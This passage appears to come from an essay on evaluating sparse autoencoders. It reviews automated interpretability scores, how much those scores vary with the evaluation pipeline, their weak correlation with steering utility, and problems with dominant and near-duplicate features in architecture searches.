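*SAEBench* (2025) is a widely used benchmark with eight measures of an autoencoder's quality, including an automated interpretability score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) observes that the measures can't be merged into a single number, so the right choice depends on what a researcher cares about. Pareto methods are designed for this kind of problem.

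### One model describes, another predicts

An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to inspect. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use language models both to explain the features and to score the explanations.

A language model reads 40 passages in which a feature fires, with the active words marked, and writes a short description of the feature. In one example, the feature was active on phrases such as "circle back", "retreat" and "return", and the model wrote that the words denote directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Another language model receives only the description and some new passages, and predicts which of them make the feature fire. This test is called detection. SAEBench's score works the same way and is the share of correct predictions.

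There are several variants. In fuzzing, some words in the new passages are marked, and the language model predicts whether the feature fires on them. In simulation, an older method, the language model predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token, and these predictions are correlated with the true values.

The strongest argument for these scores is that they are cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with an open model costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, against $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation. People would need between 1,700 and 3,300 hours to score that many, at the minute or two per neuron that Anthropic's raters took. Paulo and colleagues hope that cheap scoring will enable "feedback loops", and suggest using the scores to train describing models and tune the pipeline, which would mean optimising against the scores.

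The scores also agree reasonably well with human judgment. Raters used a four-point scale to judge how well 81 descriptions fitted passages in which the features fired. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, but only 0.34 and 0.32 for two other methods. With 81 descriptions, the true correlation for fuzzing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.8, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

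These ratings are good evidence that the scores measure how well a description fits its feature. They are weaker evidence that the scores measure understanding, because the raters didn't have to use the descriptions to predict what the language model would do. Agreement with other automatic scores is weaker evidence still. *CE-Bench* (2025), for example, offers an alternative score but tunes its sparsity penalty to match the results of existing methods.

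The choice of passages can also hide a bad description. When the describing model was given only the strongest firings, its descriptions were concise but often failed on weaker ones. Testing only on strong firings would have missed this, as happened with the neurons that Anthropic's raters inspected.

### More variation from the pipeline than from the architecture

If a designer uses such a score to choose an architecture, it should depend more on the architecture than on incidental details of the test. van der Ben and colleagues checked this on two language models, Apertus-8B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They compared four kinds of text, five random draws of example passages, two language models for writing the descriptions, three paraphrases of the descriptions and three autoencoder architectures. Most tests used between 100 and 270 features.

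The table shows how much each factor contributed to the variation in scores on Apertus-8B, in per cent.

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 39 | 46 | 29 |
| Draw of passages | 47 | 17 | 8 |
| Describing model | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Wording of the description | 5 | 13 | 57 |
| Architecture | 3 | 15 | 0 |

On Pythia-160M, the architecture contributed at most 2%. (The paper's main text differs a little from these figures, which come from its appendix. It gives 11% instead of 15% for detection, for instance.)

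A single feature's simulation score can be erratic. For one Pythia feature, five draws of passages led to almost identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. For most types of score, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

Some of the variation is legitimate, since a feature that responds to programming code should score differently on code than on Wikipedia. But this can't explain why scores also changed between two similar collections of web text. The small share of variation due to architecture isn't necessarily a flaw in the score, because even a perfect score would show no difference between the three architectures if they were equally interpretable.

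A search could also avoid much of the problem by using the same text and the same describing model for every candidate and averaging over many features. Averaging works fairly well for detection, where the average score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws on Pythia. For simulation, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. A search that drew new passages for each candidate and scored the candidates by simulation would mostly select lucky draws. The winner's score would be inflated, as with the lender's noisy quiz, but here it would reflect little real improvement.

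Fixing the pipeline makes candidates comparable, but the result may then depend on the pipeline chosen. On Pythia, standard autoencoders scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than the Matryoshka architecture on simulation, but the two were level on fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features score higher, whereas van der Ben and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found the opposite. One search over the number of features could therefore move toward more features and another toward fewer.

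Fuzzing agreed best with human raters in one study but was the least reliable score in the other, where just rewording a description could change it a lot. The number of passages may partly explain the difference. Paulo and colleagues usually tested each feature on 100 passages where it fired and 100 where it didn't, while van der Ben and colleagues used about ten where it fired. On Pythia, van der Ben and colleagues' average fuzzing scores were between 0.53 and 0.57, and guessing gives 0.5, so the scores contained little signal to begin with. They used one scoring model and one layer per language model, and don't claim that the results hold for all others. They recommend repeating the test with several random draws before comparing architectures, which takes little extra compute.

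### Easy to describe, hard to steer with

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. One practical use of autoencoders is steering, or adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to influence what it writes. If a feature stands for cake, strengthening it should make the model write about cake. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders with higher SAEBench interpretability scores are better for steering.

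They trained 90 autoencoders, covering three language models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They steered with 100 features from each, and a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If you pick two of the autoencoders at random, the one with the higher interpretability score is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If both quantities followed a normal distribution, choosing the autoencoder with the best interpretability score would improve steering a little under half as much as choosing directly by steering.

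The relationship was stronger for very sparse autoencoders. Among those with about 50 active features per token, τ was 0.54. Among those with about 520, it was −0.22, but each group had only 15 autoencoders, so the negative value is compatible with no relationship.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the best features for steering by measuring how much strengthening each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. Using only these features raised the average steering score from between 0.13 and 0.17 to between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the language model. They report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness then vanishes, based on a τ of −0.07. But this τ measures the correlation between the interpretability score and the percentage gain from selecting features, not how well the autoencoder steers afterwards. High-scoring autoencoders could gain no more than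 the others and still be better for steering after selection.

A plausible reason for the weak link is that the score tests whether a description predicts when a feature fires, whereas steering depends on what the feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was 0.6. More generally, the effects of features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to describe than those of features with high scores.

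A designer who wants to steer a model would therefore be optimising the wrong quantity by searching for high interpretability scores, though the scores would still have some use. The result matters less to someone who only wants to read the features, since a feature that is good for steering is not necessarily easy to understand.

### Dominant features and duplicates

Even for reading features, a good average score can hide problems in the features that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders and over 28,000 of their features. They call a feature dominant if it accounts for a large share of the total activation. In autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten that fired most often typically made up 7.8% of the activation, but the usual score gives them no extra weight.

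They also criticise questions limited to whether a feature fires. Suppose a feature responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, which are rare in ordinary text. A random sample of test passages probably mentions neither, so the description "Socrates" would score 100% by predicting that the feature never fires. This is less of a problem for pipelines that deliberately include passages where the feature fires. With 100 such passages, split evenly between the two topics, and 100 where the feature doesn't fire, the incomplete description would score 75%. But if the strongest firings all concern Socrates and the test uses only those, it would again score 100%.

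Their alternative, DAME, asks a language model to use the description to rank three passages on which the feature is weakly, moderately and strongly active. A random guess is right one time in six. In a test with 80 artificial features, the researchers compared each correct description with one that swapped the moderate and strong cases. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80 features, while scores based on yes-or-no questions did so for at most 22.

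Across all the autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of features averaged 61.8% on this test, and the rest averaged 64.1%. The gap is small, but it appeared in 65% of the autoencoders and persisted when the researchers changed which language models wrote and judged the descriptions. It also varied by architecture, and the table gives the percentage of correct orderings for four of the seven architectures.

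| Architecture | Average of all four quarters | Most dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 65.9 | 61.5 |
| TopK | 63.1 | 59.2 |
| Standard | 61.3 | 60.5 |
| Gated | 59.5 | 60.8 |

A search that averages over all features would rank TopK above the standard and Gated architectures, but TopK is the worst of the four when only dominant features are counted. The differences in the right-hand column are only a point or two, and the architectures weren't equally sparse, so this doesn't establish that Gated is better. It does show that the ranking can depend on how the score weights features.

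Duplicates are a separate problem that no score for single features can detect. Two features in an autoencoder may each have a clear description and a high score, yet push the model in nearly the same direction. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, dominant features had 1.64 times as many of these near-duplicates as the average active feature.

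For example, in an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together, so a reader would take them for different concepts. When the researchers added each feature's direction to the model's activations on a set of prompts, both made the word "aim" more likely by similar amounts, and their overall effects on the output were nearly the same. Zhang and Wang call this "feature sharding". The descriptions are accurate about when the two features fire, but they don't show that the features affect the output in almost the same way.

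A Pareto search might make this worse. Sparser autoencoders generally had more dominant features, and sparsity is an obvious objective to combine with an interpretability score. Splitting a concept into several narrow features may also raise the average score, because each part is easy to describe. Nobody has shown that a search would do this, but a designer could check by tracking the DAME score of the dominant features and the number of near-duplicates among them, without using either as an objective. If the interpretability score rose over the generations while either measurement got worse, the higher score would probably not mean that the autoencoder had become easier to understand.
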